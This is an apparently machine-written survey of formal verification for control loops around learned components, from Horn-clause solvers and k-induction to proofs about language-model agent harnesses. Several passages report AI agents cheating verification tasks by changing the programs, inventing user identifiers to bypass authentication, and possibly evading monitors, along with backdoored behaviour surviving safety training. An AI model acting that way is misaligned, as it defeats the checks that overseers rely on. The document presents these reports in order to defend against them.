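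To place a box inside the set, the algorithm needs an action that keeps every state in the box within the set. There are infinitely many possible actions, so Ye and colleagues bound the next state by linear functions of the action u. For example, if the next position is between 2u + 1 and 2u + 3 and must stay between 0 and 10, the answer can change only at u = −0.5 and u = 3.5. These values divide the range of actions into pieces, and testing one action from each piece is enough. The resulting set is safe for the model, so its value for a real machine depends on how accurately the equation and the network together describe that machine.

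### Induction over several steps

An ordinary induction proof covers one step at a time. A k-induction proof shows that no bad state occurs in the first k states of any run, and that k consecutive good states are always followed by another good one. The longer history can rule out unreachable good states that lead to bad ones, without an extra lemma.

In the budget loop, plain k-induction cannot prove s ≤ 100 for any k, because the loop can stay at the earlier counterexample to induction, s = 100 and r = 5, by rejecting any number of proposals before a settlement breaks the limit. The standard remedy is to require the k states to be different, which is valid because the shortest run to a bad state never repeats a state. With this requirement, k = 2 is enough to prove the property without the lemma s + r ≤ 100. An accepted proposal leaves s + r ≤ 100, and a settlement from one good state to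 another leaves r = 0, so neither can lead to a good state from which the next settlement breaks the limit.

With a learned controller, the formula for k steps contains up to k copies of the network, so verifying even a small network can take a lot of computation. Mandal and colleagues therefore designed their docking controller for verification before training it. They reduced each of its two hidden layers from 256 units to 20, replaced smooth activation functions with ReLU, and removed the inputs for the current speed and the speed limit. They also changed the training reward to use the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the target, because their induction argument used the same measure.

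They then used k-induction to verify that the spacecraft eventually reaches a square 0.7 metres wide around the target. This is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, and safety proofs don't establish it. The craft started within 5 metres instead of the original 150, and they were still extending the method to longer distances.

k-induction and barriers can also work together. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) combines them for systems whose equations of motion are unknown.

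### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how long their guarantees last, what they can model and what an engineer gets when a proof fails.

| Method | Horizon | Dynamics | Use of the network's internals | Automation | Evidence on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn clauses with a guard or contract | Unlimited | Discrete steps, mainly linear arithmetic | None | The solver finds the invariant, but people usually write the contract | A run of the loop, which the real component might never cause |
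| Combined program and network analysis | Unlimited in principle, 50 steps in Racetrack | Whatever the program computes | Output ranges for the inputs that can occur | High, after choosing how to represent sets | Start states without a proof |
| Reachability tools | Fixed deadline, unless cells cover all states | Nonlinear differential equations | Output bounds at every control step | High, but often with tuning and splitting | A violating run, or no answer |
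| Barrier certificates | Usually unlimited | Nonlinear equations | Needed if the network is the controller | Training and checking can be automatic | A state where the proposed certificate fails |
| Controlled invariant sets | Unlimited | Nonlinear steps, including a learned model of the physics | Needed only for a network in the physical model | High | Undecided states |
| k-induction | Unlimited | Whatever the verifier can encode | Up to k copies of the network | High, after choosing k and the property | A short run that may start from an unreachable state |

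Horn clauses are best for payment limits, permissions and other rules that software can enforce without predicting the component's choices. They also work well when engineers often retrain or replace the component. Combined analysis is better when a small, fixed network makes decisions inside ordinary code and no short contract is available, as in Racetrack.

A reachability tool is usually the first thing to try for a manoeuvre with a known end and reliable equations, because it can find a concrete failure as well as a proof. If the machine has to run indefinitely, a barrier certificate is more suitable for a fixed controller, and a controlled invariant set for one that engineers expect to replace. k-induction is most useful when the property is nearly inductive and the network is small enough to copy several times.

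A single system may need more than one proof method. In a delivery drone, for example, a controlled invariant set could define which movements are safe near a building. The flight software would have to check every proposed movement against that set, including after a change of mode or a lost message. A Horn-clause solver could prove that the software always makes this check, without modeling the drone's aerodynamics.

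## Can software around language-model agents be verified this way?

The software around a language-model agent is well suited to this kind of proof because it runs in discrete steps and engineers often replace the model. Several groups have proved that such software obeys its rules over runs of any length, although none of those described below used a CHC solver to find the invariant. The value of these proofs depends largely on what the agent's tools can do.

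### The agent loop and its guards

For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a typical agent loop so they could test its parts separately. "Harness" is a common name for the software around the model. Like Codex, their harness repeatedly calls the model, calls a tool and updates the history. Before calling the tool, it parses the model's reply into an action, such as "edit file" with a path, the old text and the new text, and its guards check that action. If the action fails, the harness adds an error message to the history, and the model can try something else.

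Three guards protect the workspace. The first finds where a path leads, following symbolic links, and rejects it if it leaves the project folder. The second rejects changes to a file that the agent has not read in the current session, or that has changed since the agent read it. The third sorts actions into "allow", "ask" and "deny". A step budget limits the length of the run.

### The PocketFlow proof

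In PocketFlow, the small framework that Moon and Varshney verified, an agent is a graph of nodes, and the action each node returns determines which node runs next. The model can choose among four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read only files under a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. The model's output is a havoc, meaning an arbitrary value, so the model may request any file or tool at any time.

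The proof relates two state machines. The abstract one is a short statement of the rules, and the concrete one models PocketFlow's loop in detail. The soundness theorem has three premises:

- The abstract machine obeys the policy whatever actions it receives.
- The two machines start in matching states. From then on, every concrete step matches an abstract step that responds to the same action, and the resulting states match too.
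- If an abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete step that it matches.

The concrete machine therefore obeys the policy at every step, whichever actions the model returns. The proof is by induction. The first concrete state matches an abstract state, and each further concrete step extends the matching abstract run by one step. If the model returns a request to read a password file outside the workspace, for example, both machines take a step with no outside effect.

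The matching argument still needs an inductive invariant, because the steps have to match only in states that the loop can reach. Moon and Varshney's invariant includes the limit on the step count and a condition that keeps the history's length consistent with that count. Claude language models, rather than a CHC solver, produced the invariant. They also wrote the specification and the rest of the proof, and Dafny checked the result. When Dafny rejected a proof, the models repaired it and tried again. Dafny then compiled the verified loop to Python.

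Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The test was modest, since it covered two small agents with four kinds of action, and they leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

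The guarantee also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through typed actions that the loop checks. A typed action has a fixed form, such as "read" followed by a path. Suppose an approved tool runs a project's tests, which the agent wrote. The loop checks only the tool call, so the proof does not rule out tests that delete files or contact a server. They therefore recommend running the verified loop inside a sandbox.

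### A rule about an empty list

A language model may write a specification that is too easy to satisfy. If it has seen the code, it might simply describe what the code does and present that as the safety property. Moon and Varshney therefore compared runs in which the model writing the property could see the code with runs in which it saw only the action types and a template. They also required Dafny to reject two sabotaged versions of each proof, one with most of the invariant removed and one with a plausible mistake introduced by a language model.

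A different problem arose with the document agent. Its important action is reading a document, and it keeps a list of the documents it has read, but the template only had a list of tool calls. Without access to the code, the model treated each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools became a rule about approved documents. With access to the code, the model separated documents from tool calls and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be approved then held because there were no tool calls to check. This version passed all the tests, even though no rule covered the documents.

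The empty list has the same effect as the empty relations that Spacer returned for unknown functions, and the same kind of check can detect it. A query that tests whether the list always stays empty should return "unsafe". Moon and Varshney propose such a check, but their pipeline did not yet have one.

### The policy as Horn clauses

An IC3-style solver could do some of the work that the language models did here. Let n be the number of steps taken and N the limit. Give every path a number d, and let the array w hold the results of the path test, so that w[d] = 1 if path d is inside the workspace and 0 otherwise. The model may name any path, so d is a havoc:

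- Start: n = 0 ∧ N ≥ 0 → Loop(n, N, w)
- Admit: Loop(n, N, w) ∧ n < N ∧ w[d] = 1 → Open(n, N, w, d)
- Done: Open(n, N, w, d) → Loop(n + 1, N, w)
- Reject: Loop(n, N, w) ∧ n < N ∧ w[d] ≠ 1 → Loop(n + 1, N, w)
- Steps: Loop(n, N, w) ∧ n > N → false
- Paths: Open(n, N, w, d) ∧ w[d] ≠ 1 → false

One solution is n ≤ N for Loop and n < N ∧ w[d] = 1 for Open. A solver should find this without help. Working backwards from n > N, it reaches Open with n ≥ N, which Admit never allows, so the only lemma it needs beyond the two properties is n < N. The same approach works for a list of approved tools, with a second table.

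The solver could also find counting mistakes. A model can request several tool calls in one reply. If each call counts as a step but the loop compares n with N only once per reply, a reply with three calls at n = 9 and N = 10 raises n to 12.

The clauses leave out the text of the path. They hold for every table w, so the proof shows that the loop opens only paths that passed the test, but not that the test is correct. Moon and Varshney's rule requires a path to start with the workspace's name. The path "/work/../etc/passwd" starts with "/work" but leads outside it, so such a rule protects the workspace only if other code has already resolved the path. Proving this inside the clauses would require the solver to project and interpolate formulas about strings of any length, which is much harder than doing the same for integers. Verifying or testing the path function separately is more practical.

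Histories are hard for a different reason. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers the whole list of recorded reads, so its invariant has the form "for every position i in the list, the path at i is in the workspace". The lemmas shown so far involve only a fixed number of values. The Paths clause avoids the list by checking each read as it happens.

Read-before-write does need some memory, but only about one file at a time. Let R be the harness's table of files it has read, and choose any file f before the run starts. Add a flag q, used only in the proof, that is 1 if the agent has read f in the current session. With Z for a table of zeros, the clauses are:

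- Start: true → Sess(Z, f, 0)
- Read f: Sess(R, f, q) → Sess(R[f := 1], f, 1)
- Read another file: Sess(R, f, q) ∧ g ≠ f → Sess(R[g := 1], f, q)
- New session: Sess(R, f, q) → Sess(Z, f, 0)
- Write: Sess(R, f, q) ∧ R[f] = 1 ∧ q = 0 → false

The last clause requires that the guard never accept a write to f unless the agent has read f in this session. The invariant is "R[f] ≠ 1 or q = 1". Since f could be any file, the proof covers all of them, however long the history. If the programmer forgets to clear R when a session ends, the solver can report a short failing run: read f, start a new session, write f. This approach fails when a rule depends on the whole history at once, such as a rule that the entries in a payment log add up to the balance. The engineer then has to add a running total to the state.

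### Other proofs about agent loops

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) verified a permission checker with limited quotas. Like the guard in the budget loop, it deducts from the quota before the tool runs, and it does not restore the quota if the call fails. They mainly study what happens when an application changes its permissions. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, and its task is to delete A and then B. The application then widens the first permission to cover either file. The checker uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened one, and the agent can then delete A again but not B.

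Shivakumar and colleagues show that a permission change keeps every old workflow working by relating the old usage counters to the new ones. Whenever the old permissions allow a call, the new ones must allow it too, and the counters must stay related afterwards. By induction, this covers call sequences of every finite length. Such a relation is an inductive invariant of two checkers running side by side, so a CHC solver could plausibly search for it. In *Agenra*, a Python program proposes the relation and the theorem prover Lean checks it. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote as tests, the checks approved exactly the 21 that preserved the workflows. The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time and that the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean is correct.

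*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also uses Lean, but to verify the guard itself. Its policies can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has looked up an order before changing it. The paper proves that, for every possible history, the guard's decision agrees with the formal meaning of the policy. In simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. A proof like this could justify a clause such as Admit, but the loop's invariant is still needed to show what follows from many admitted calls together.

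AgentVerify is closer to the automatic search in an IC3-style solver. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), it represents the software around the model as a finite-state machine, lets the language model make any choice, and uses a model checker to test rules about memory, tool calls and human approval. However, a finite-state machine cannot hold an unbounded counter or table. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* also treats the model as an adversary, but it checks only a limited number of steps. With 10 permitted capabilities, 8 steps already allow about 210 million sequences.

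### Checking plans and generated programs

Many researchers check the agent's plan instead of the loop that carries it out. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agent safety and found that the verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. A coding task can take hundreds of actions. Because the agent usually chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, there is no complete plan to check in advance, but a proof about the loop does not need one.

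Some agents follow a fixed workflow. *Agentproof* (2026) combines the workflow's graph with an automaton for each rule and checks every reachable combination of workflow node and automaton state, so its result holds for runs of any length. Dantas and colleagues report that 55% of the 18 workflows they examined broke a rule requiring human approval, and that *Agentproof* takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

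Plan checks can also catch problems that a guard on single actions misses, such as a plan that cancels a booking before finding out whether another is available. But someone has to express the task formally first, and if the formal version is wrong, a plan can pass the check and still fail at the real task. In one benchmark described in the survey, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems into a formal language. The output was well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

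Guard rules can have similar errors. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into guards, reports that simple checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. Some rules read an argument that the guarded tool does not have, so they would have blocked every call to that tool. The checks compare names and use no solver. They can find this kind of mistake but not a well-formed rule that does not match the policy.

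*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) verifies programs that are written by a language model and also call language models. The planning model writes each program in Dafny and gives every model call a contract. At run time, the program checks each answer against its contract and, if the answer fails, calls the model again with the error as feedback. After a fixed number of failures, the program runs a fallback that Dafny has already proved correct. For a call that should return a number between l and u, the fallback clamps the value to that range.

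Dafny then proves that the whole program meets its specification, assuming only that each call meets its contract. Since either the check or the fallback enforces every contract, the proof holds for all settings of the called models. Banerjee and colleagues can therefore keep training the models without redoing the proof. The method needs contracts that a program can evaluate at run time, so it could not enforce c ≤ e in the estimate loop.

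In one test, the agent had to add annotations to Dafny programs so that they would verify. Agents have cheated at this task by changing the program, so the contract allowed only annotations to change, and the fallback returned the original program. *SEVerA* solved 97.0% of the problems with no violations, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. The fallback satisfies the contract without solving the problem, so the success rate reflects the model's ability and not the proof.

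### Narrow and wide interfaces

Moon and Varshney argue that a guarantee about the loop is stronger than one about the language model because it does not depend on how the model behaves. Safety training and monitoring do depend on the model's behaviour. Researchers have built models whose hidden bad behaviour survived standard safety training, and models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reach their answers. A more capable model might evade a monitor, but it cannot make a verified loop emit an action that the policy forbids. It can get around the proof only through gaps in the policy or differences between the running system and the formal model of it that was verified.

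The guarantee can be very weak. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if the interface includes a shell, the guarantee depends on what the shell can do. A guard can easily check the path in a "read file" action, but a shell command may build the path from variables, or write a script and run it. No simple test of the command's text can determine which files it will open. The loop can still limit the number of commands, but a single command can delete the project.

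Developers also have a reason to use wide interfaces such as the shell. Fan and colleagues found that models with weak shell skills do better with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, but models with strong shell skills can work with the shell alone at much lower cost. In their harness, the file tools enforce the read-before-write rule, so removing the tools also removes that guard.

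Sankar and colleagues chose to block shell commands and other tools whose effects their guard cannot determine. When they attacked the agents with malicious instructions, such tools accounted for 13% of the blocked calls. In their strictest tests, the guard allowed the agents only to read data. In telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, this reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed about 75% of ordinary tasks with or without the guard. But across all seven kinds of application, success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the guard also blocked legitimate changes.

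Blocking actions one at a time may also achieve less than it seems. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which guards stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. This is a single study, however, and in Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, where the guard explained each refusal to the agent, overall task success changed only from 72.7% to 70.9%.

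Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to relying on any single layer of checks in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Software can compare the plan with the user's permissions before the robot moves, but it needs current sensor data to detect that one room is closed, and it can check the robot's speed only while the robot is moving. They propose a separate contract for each stage, with a stated probability that the contract holds. If each of three contracts holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97. This approach covers more than a proof about actions and policy, but it doesn't provide certainty, and Bensalem and colleagues say that estimating the probabilities from real runs is still an open problem.

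Some guarantees can survive a wide interface, because effect exclusivity can hold for one kind of effect and fail for others. Suppose a coding agent has a shell in a sandbox that contains no payment credentials and cannot reach the payment service or the process that runs the budget loop. The agent can damage any file in the sandbox, but every payment has to go through the budget loop, so the proof that spending never exceeds 100 still applies.

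## How often do solvers succeed, and do language models help them?

A person can check the invariants of the budget loop and the read-before-write rule by hand. For a larger loop, an engineer needs to know how likely a solver is to finish, since no solver can settle every set of clauses. The best evidence comes from CHC-COMP, the annual competition for Horn-clause solvers, which began in 2018.

### The competition

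The organisers sort publicly submitted problems into tracks by the kind of data and clauses the problems use. In 2025, each solver had 30 minutes per problem on a machine with eight cores and 30 gigabytes of memory. The ranking depends on how many answers are correct and on running time, and proving safety counts as much as finding a bug.

*2025 Extended Report* (Ernst, Morales and Bajczi, 2025) lists ten entrants and the winner of each track. The counts in this table come from the results CHC-COMP published afterwards.

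| Track | Problems | Winner | Safe | Unsafe | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, linear clauses | 1,312 | Golem | 762 | 410 | 89% |
| Integers, nonlinear clauses | 1,266 | Golem | 734 | 429 | 92% |
| Integers and arrays, linear | 139 | Eldarica | 53 | 18 | 51% |
| Integers and arrays, nonlinear | 1,728 | Eldarica | 1,022 | 678 | 98% |
| Data types such as lists and trees | 1,045 | ChocoCatalia | 297 | 146 | 42% |
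| Data types and arrays | 3,585 | Eldarica | 1,981 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Bit-vectors | 559 | Eldarica | 117 | 151 | 48% |
| Real numbers, linear clauses | 274 | Golem | 203 | 29 | 85% |

(The slides by Ernst and colleagues attach the totals 1,045 and 3,585 to the opposite tracks, but Eldarica alone solved 2,981 problems in the one with arrays.)

The ranking in the table is less firm than it looks. The CHC-COMP organisers chose the winners by accepting every answer as correct, although they knew that some answers contradicted each other. The published counts exclude those answers. Nobody entered Spacer that year, and the organisers mistakenly left MuCyc, Tsukada and Unno's solver, out of the nonlinear integer track. MuCyc came second to Golem in the linear track, so it might have changed the order in the nonlinear one.

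In 2026 eight solvers competed, and the organisers ran Spacer as a ninth outside the ranking. Bajczi and Britikov (2026) announced preliminary results in May, in which Eldarica comfortably won the overall category. On about 20 problems, the solvers that answered were split evenly between "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable".

Spacer left 220 linear and 64 nonlinear integer problems unresolved, according to Jiang. Weiser, Esen and Rümmer count 1,406 and 1,287 problems in the 2026 versions of these tracks in *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (2026). Spacer therefore failed on about 16% of the linear problems and 5% of the nonlinear ones. These rates are approximate because the organisers excluded a few problems that changed at the last minute. Golem's failure rates the year before were similar, at 11% and 8% on a slightly smaller set.

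### How the solvers differ

These solvers fail on different problems because they search in different ways. For example, if the budget loop has the faulty guard s + a ≤ 100 and each proposal is at most 1, Spacer needs 102 levels to find the bug.

One of Golem's several search engines, transition power abstraction, builds a sequence of relations in which the n-th covers everything the loop can do in up to 2ⁿ steps, and perhaps more. The number of steps it checks starts at 1 and doubles each time, so the seventh doubling, at 128 steps, already covers the failing run.

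LoAT uses loop acceleration, which replaces any number of repetitions of a step with one formula. Accepting a proposal of 1 leaves s alone and adds 1 to r, so a solver of this kind can add a clause such as

Inv(s, r) ∧ s ≤ 99 ∧ n ≥ 1 → Inv(s, r + n).

One use of this clause with n = 101 replaces 101 uses of Accept. In the 2025 linear integer track, LoAT and Golem each found 410 bugs, but LoAT proved 140 fewer programs safe.

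Eldarica works with a short list of conditions and records only which of them hold at each point, a method called predicate abstraction. If the guard is correct but the only condition is s ≤ 100, a settlement still seems able to break the limit, because the abstraction doesn't record how large r can be. Eldarica checks whether a real run can fail this way. If not, it uses interpolation to find a new condition that rules out the apparent failure, perhaps s + r ≤ 100, and tries again.

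Other solvers answered many of the problems that Spacer failed in the 2026 competition. Of those 284 problems, Jiang kept the 260 on which a newer version of Spacer also ran out of time after 30 minutes. In the competition, LoAT had answered 150 of the 202 linear problems among them, and Golem had answered 84. Eldarica had answered 23 of the 58 nonlinear ones.

*Bit-Vector CHC Solving for Binary Analysis and Binary Analysis for Bit-Vector CHC Solving* (2026) reports that, of 1,966 problems taken from compiled programs, Eldarica solved 1,055 and Spacer solved 1,053. Both solvers succeeded on only 874, and at least one succeeded on 1,234, or 63%. Spacer's median time on the problems it solved was 0.72 seconds. An engineer whose solver has run for ten minutes may therefore gain more by trying another solver than by waiting.

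Even a very simple method can solve problems that others cannot. Weiser and colleagues tested symbolic execution, which applies the clauses forwards from the start and never looks for an invariant. With three minutes per problem, it found 282 bugs in the linear integer track, compared with 293 for Eldarica's main engine. It proved only 151 programs safe, compared with Eldarica's 540, because it can prove safety only once it has explored every derivation. For 20 of those 151 programs, it was the only method they tried that could prove safety.

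### Which results apply to control loops

The budget loop belongs in the linear integer track. The estimate loop, with its relation M, belongs in the nonlinear track. The budget loop also belongs there if its guard is a separate function. The best solvers solve about nine in ten problems in both tracks.

The rules for coding agents also need tables, such as the list of files the agent has read. Their clauses are linear and use arrays. The 2025 winner of the track for such clauses settled only half of the problems, though the track has just 139. Arrays alone don't explain the difficulty, because Eldarica settled 98% of the nonlinear problems with arrays. A loop modelled with fixed-width numbers, to catch overflow, belongs in the bit-vector track, where the winner also settled about half.

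None of these shares is the probability that a solver will succeed on a new loop. Ernst and colleagues describe the collection as problems of varied features and difficulty that accumulated over the years, and say it is unclear which ones are interesting. The organisers did not draw the problems from deployed controllers or agent software, and no track is devoted to programs that call a learned component.

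This matters less for a component that the engineer models with a havoc, because an arbitrary proposal a from a language model then looks the same in the clauses as an arbitrary input from a user or a file. Verification problems often contain such inputs. For instance, the example program in the paper by Weiser and colleagues starts from an arbitrary number and repeats its loop an arbitrary number of times.

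Competition results are a poorer guide when safety depends on a contract for the learned component. A competition problem is satisfiable if any solution exists, so a solver earns full credit even for a vacuous solution. Solvers are not required to find a weak contract, and the competition cannot measure whether a real component would meet it. All eight tracks also use linear arithmetic or bit-vectors, whereas modeling a loop that steers a vehicle usually requires nonlinear equations.

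### Why a wrong suggestion cannot make a proof unsound

When a solver's own search fails to find an invariant, a language model can suggest one. Language models are well suited to this because their suggestions don't have to be reliable. The solver accepts a suggested invariant as a proof only after checking initiation, consecution and sufficiency, regardless of where it came from.

Suppose a language model suggests the invariant r ≤ 50 for the budget loop with the correct guard. The solver rejects this suggestion because accepting a proposal of 10 from s = 0, r = 50 breaks the condition. It would also reject s ≤ 100, which is true but not inductive. Both suggestions waste some time, and the program can send the failing state back to the model as a hint.

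*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this check that runs two verifier queries in parallel. The first tests whether the suggested condition always holds, and the second tests whether the safety property holds assuming that condition. The suggestion s + r ≤ 100 passes both, which proves the property. The false suggestion s = 0 passes the second, because s = 0 implies s ≤ 100, but fails the first, so the result is inconclusive.

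If the second query finds a violation, the bug is real even if the suggestion is wrong. An assumption can only remove runs of the program, so any failing run that remains is also a run of the original. Wei and colleagues prove that both kinds of verdict are correct if the verifier's answers are correct.

The protection depends on letting the language model only make suggestions. If it could also edit the clauses or the safety property, it could make the problem easier, as agents did when they changed the programs they were supposed to annotate.

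### Results on small programs

Language models now do very well on textbook loops. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, combined three OpenAI reasoning models with Z3 on Code2Inv, a set of 133 C programs. ESBMC, a conventional verifier, had solved 68 of them, a system trained by reinforcement learning had solved 92, and an earlier system built on GPT-4 had solved 107. Each of the three reasoning models solved all 133, and one of them, o1, succeeded on its first suggestion every time. The set is now too easy to distinguish between good methods.

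When a model fails, the cause is often a small mistake. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that counts j from 1 up to m. After the loop ends, j > m. The model's reasoning then used j = m + 1, but its suggested invariant lacked the condition j ≤ m + 1 that would justify this.

The tool LORIS asks a language model to explain why an invariant it suggested, which failed, should work. It then has a model translate the explanation into short implications and checks each with an SMT solver. In one example, the model was first told only that its invariant was true but too weak, and it replaced a good condition with the property it was trying to prove. The solver then found that the step "j > m implies j = m + 1" was false, and when given this specific error, the model added the missing condition.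 With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs and 47 of 50 others that involve nonlinear arithmetic. All of these programs have a single loop.

### When a conventional verifier has more time

Wei and colleagues used a harder test and a stronger baseline. They tested 866 programs from the software verification competition SV-COMP, averaging 52 lines, some with several loops, functions or arrays. The baseline was UAutomizer, a leading verifier that finds its own invariants. The measured times include the wait for the language model.

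With a limit of 60 seconds, UAutomizer solved 21 programs using suggestions from gpt-5.2, the best of nine models, that it could not solve alone. With 500 seconds, it solved only one more program with suggestions than without. Asking the model for eight suggestions and keeping the most useful raised these gains to 25 and 3. On this set, the models mostly helped the verifier solve programs sooner that it would have solved anyway with more time.

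To find out why, Wei and colleagues examined 50 suggestions on which the verifier ran out of time. Only 7 were false. In 19 cases, the model had repeated the property to be proved, and in 4 more it had nearly done so. Repeating the property for the budget loop would mean suggesting s ≤ 100, which leaves the verifier with its original problem. Another 9 suggestions were true but trivial, such as simple bounds. Five were strong conditions that the verifier could not handle in time, and in the remaining 6 cases the program's assertion was false.

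Results were more favourable on a second test, an existing set of problems that UAutomizer cannot solve within ten minutes. Quokka with gpt-5.2 solved 24 of them, all within 250 seconds. An older system, LEMUR, solved 20 with the same model and a limit of 500 seconds. Language models can therefore help solve problems that a conventional verifier cannot solve in ten minutes, but such problems were rare among the 866.

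### HornCraft

HornCraft, a system Jiang presented in October 2026, first runs Spacer, a conventional solver, for up to ten seconds. If Spacer doesn't finish, HornCraft gives the clauses to a language model, gpt-5.6-sol, which generates possible ways to prove the program safe or unsafe. A solver checks each one, and HornCraft returns the results to the model before it tries again.

To prove safety, the model generates many small conditions, and a method called Houdini filters them. Houdini assumes that all the conditions hold before a step, drops any that can fail after it, and repeats the check on the rest. Given s ≤ 100, s + r ≤ 100 and r ≤ 50 for the budget loop, it drops the last and keeps the other two, which together form the invariant. The model can also trigger another short run of Spacer that starts from the conditions proved so far. HornCraft then collects any lemmas that Spacer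 has shown to hold after any number of steps, an idea it takes from CIll.

The new part, which concerns bugs, has the model suggest a relation that covers many steps at once. Jiang calls this relation a derivation power under-approximation, and it must contain only jumps that the loop can make.

For the budget loop with the faulty guard, the language model might output a relation in which two steps can take the loop from (s, r) to (s, r + 2) whenever s ≤ 99. It must also give the intermediate state, here (s, r + 1). The solver substitutes that state into two copies of Accept and confirms that both steps are possible. It would reject a relation that ended at (s, r + 3), because one of the two steps would need a proposal above 1.

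Having the model supply the middle state keeps the check simple. Otherwise, the solver would have to prove that a suitable middle state exists for every pair of endpoints, which is much harder. However, a correct relation fails the check if the model supplies the wrong middle state.

Once the solver has accepted the two-step relation, two copies of it justify a four-step relation, and further doubling gives relations of up to 64 steps. Since 101 = 64 + 32 + 4 + 1, four jumps take the loop from the start to r = 101. A settlement then makes s = 101. In Jiang's own example, the benchmark with 1,000 iterations, two 500-step relations connect the start to the failure.

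HornCraft settled 228 of the 260 problems that Spacer had failed to solve, proving 186 safe and 42 unsafe. The competition had no expected answer for 40 of the 260, and HornCraft settled 26 of those. It also corrected one expected answer by finding a derivation of false for a problem that the competition had listed as safe solely on the basis of LoAT's result.

Jiang then reran the same problems without the multi-step relations. The total solved fell to 202, and the number proved unsafe fell from 42 to 22. The drop in unsafe results came from linear problems, where the count fell from 38 to 17, while on nonlinear problems it rose from 4 to 5. The number proved safe fell only from 186 to 180, so most of HornCraft's successes came from the suggested conditions and the guided runs of Spacer.

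Each configuration ran only once on each problem. Language models can give different answers from one run to the next, and Jiang accepts that the small gap between 180 and 186 may be due to chance. The drop from 38 to 17 is harder to attribute to chance.

Jiang also wrote or adapted six families of problems with very long derivations, 49 problems in all. Spacer solved 12, HornCraft without multi-step relations solved 27, and the full system solved 42. In one version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, an 82-step proof represented more than two million uses of the original clauses. These families were designed to test long derivations, so the results show what the technique can do rather than how often an engineer would need it.

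HornCraft had the same limits as the competition, 30 minutes and 30 gigabytes per problem. The linear problems it solved took a median of 105 seconds and the nonlinear ones 384 seconds, with most of that time spent on the language model. A typical linear problem used about 97,000 tokens of input and 4,500 of output. A typical nonlinear problem used 1.94 million and 21,000, although about 96% of all the input was repeated text the service had stored from earlier requests. Jiang tested only integer arithmetic, so the results do not cover bit-vectors or the arrays that agent rules need.

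These results are hard to compare with Quokka's single extra program, though they look far better, because the two tests measure different things. Quokka's test allowed an older model one suggestion per program, while HornCraft's newer model could revise its suggestions for half an hour. Quokka's test also counted gains over a whole collection of programs, most of which the baseline could solve, whereas HornCraft was tested only on problems that Spacer had failed to solve.

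The comparison with Spacer alone also overstates the need for a language model. Of the 202 linear problems Spacer left open, LoAT had already answered 150, though at least one of those answers was wrong, and HornCraft settled 186. HornCraft's clearest contribution was settling 45 of the 52 problems that both Spacer and LoAT had left open. If Spacer fails on a loop, an engineer should therefore try LoAT, Golem and Eldarica next, and turn to a language model if they fail too.

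## What can a "safe" verdict leave uncovered?

A "safe" verdict applies only to the clauses, so the running system can still exceed its limits. Even the budget loop can overspend after a solver has declared its clauses safe.

### Errors in the solver

Horn solvers are large programs and sometimes return wrong answers. *Interrogation Testing of CHC Solvers* (Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them with HornGator, a tool that changes a problem in ways that keep the correct answer known. For example, if a solver has derived false from a set of clauses, HornGator can delete a clause that the derivation never used, and the answer should still be "unsatisfiable". The testing found 21 bugs, seven of them in Spacer, and the developers have fixed 18. Eight of the bugs could make a solver answer "satisfiable" when the clauses have no solution, which would make an unsafe program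 look safe.

One of these eight, in Golem, shows up with only four clauses:

- x < y → P(x, y)
- P(x, 1) → Q
- Q ∧ P(x, 7) ∧ x > y → R(y)
- R(3) → false

The first clause gives P(0, 1) and P(4, 7), and Q follows from P(0, 1). Since 4 > 3, the third clause gives R(3), and the fourth gives false. Golem nevertheless returned "satisfiable". The competition problem that led HornGator to this example has almost 18,000 lines, far too many to check the answer by hand.

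Rechecking the invariant catches every error of this kind, provided the checker is right, because if the clauses have no solution, any invariant the solver returns must violate at least one of them. Otoni, Blicha and colleagues (2023) automated this recheck in *CHC Model Validation with Proof Guarantees*, using an SMT solver to check the clauses one at a time, as in the earlier table for the budget loop.

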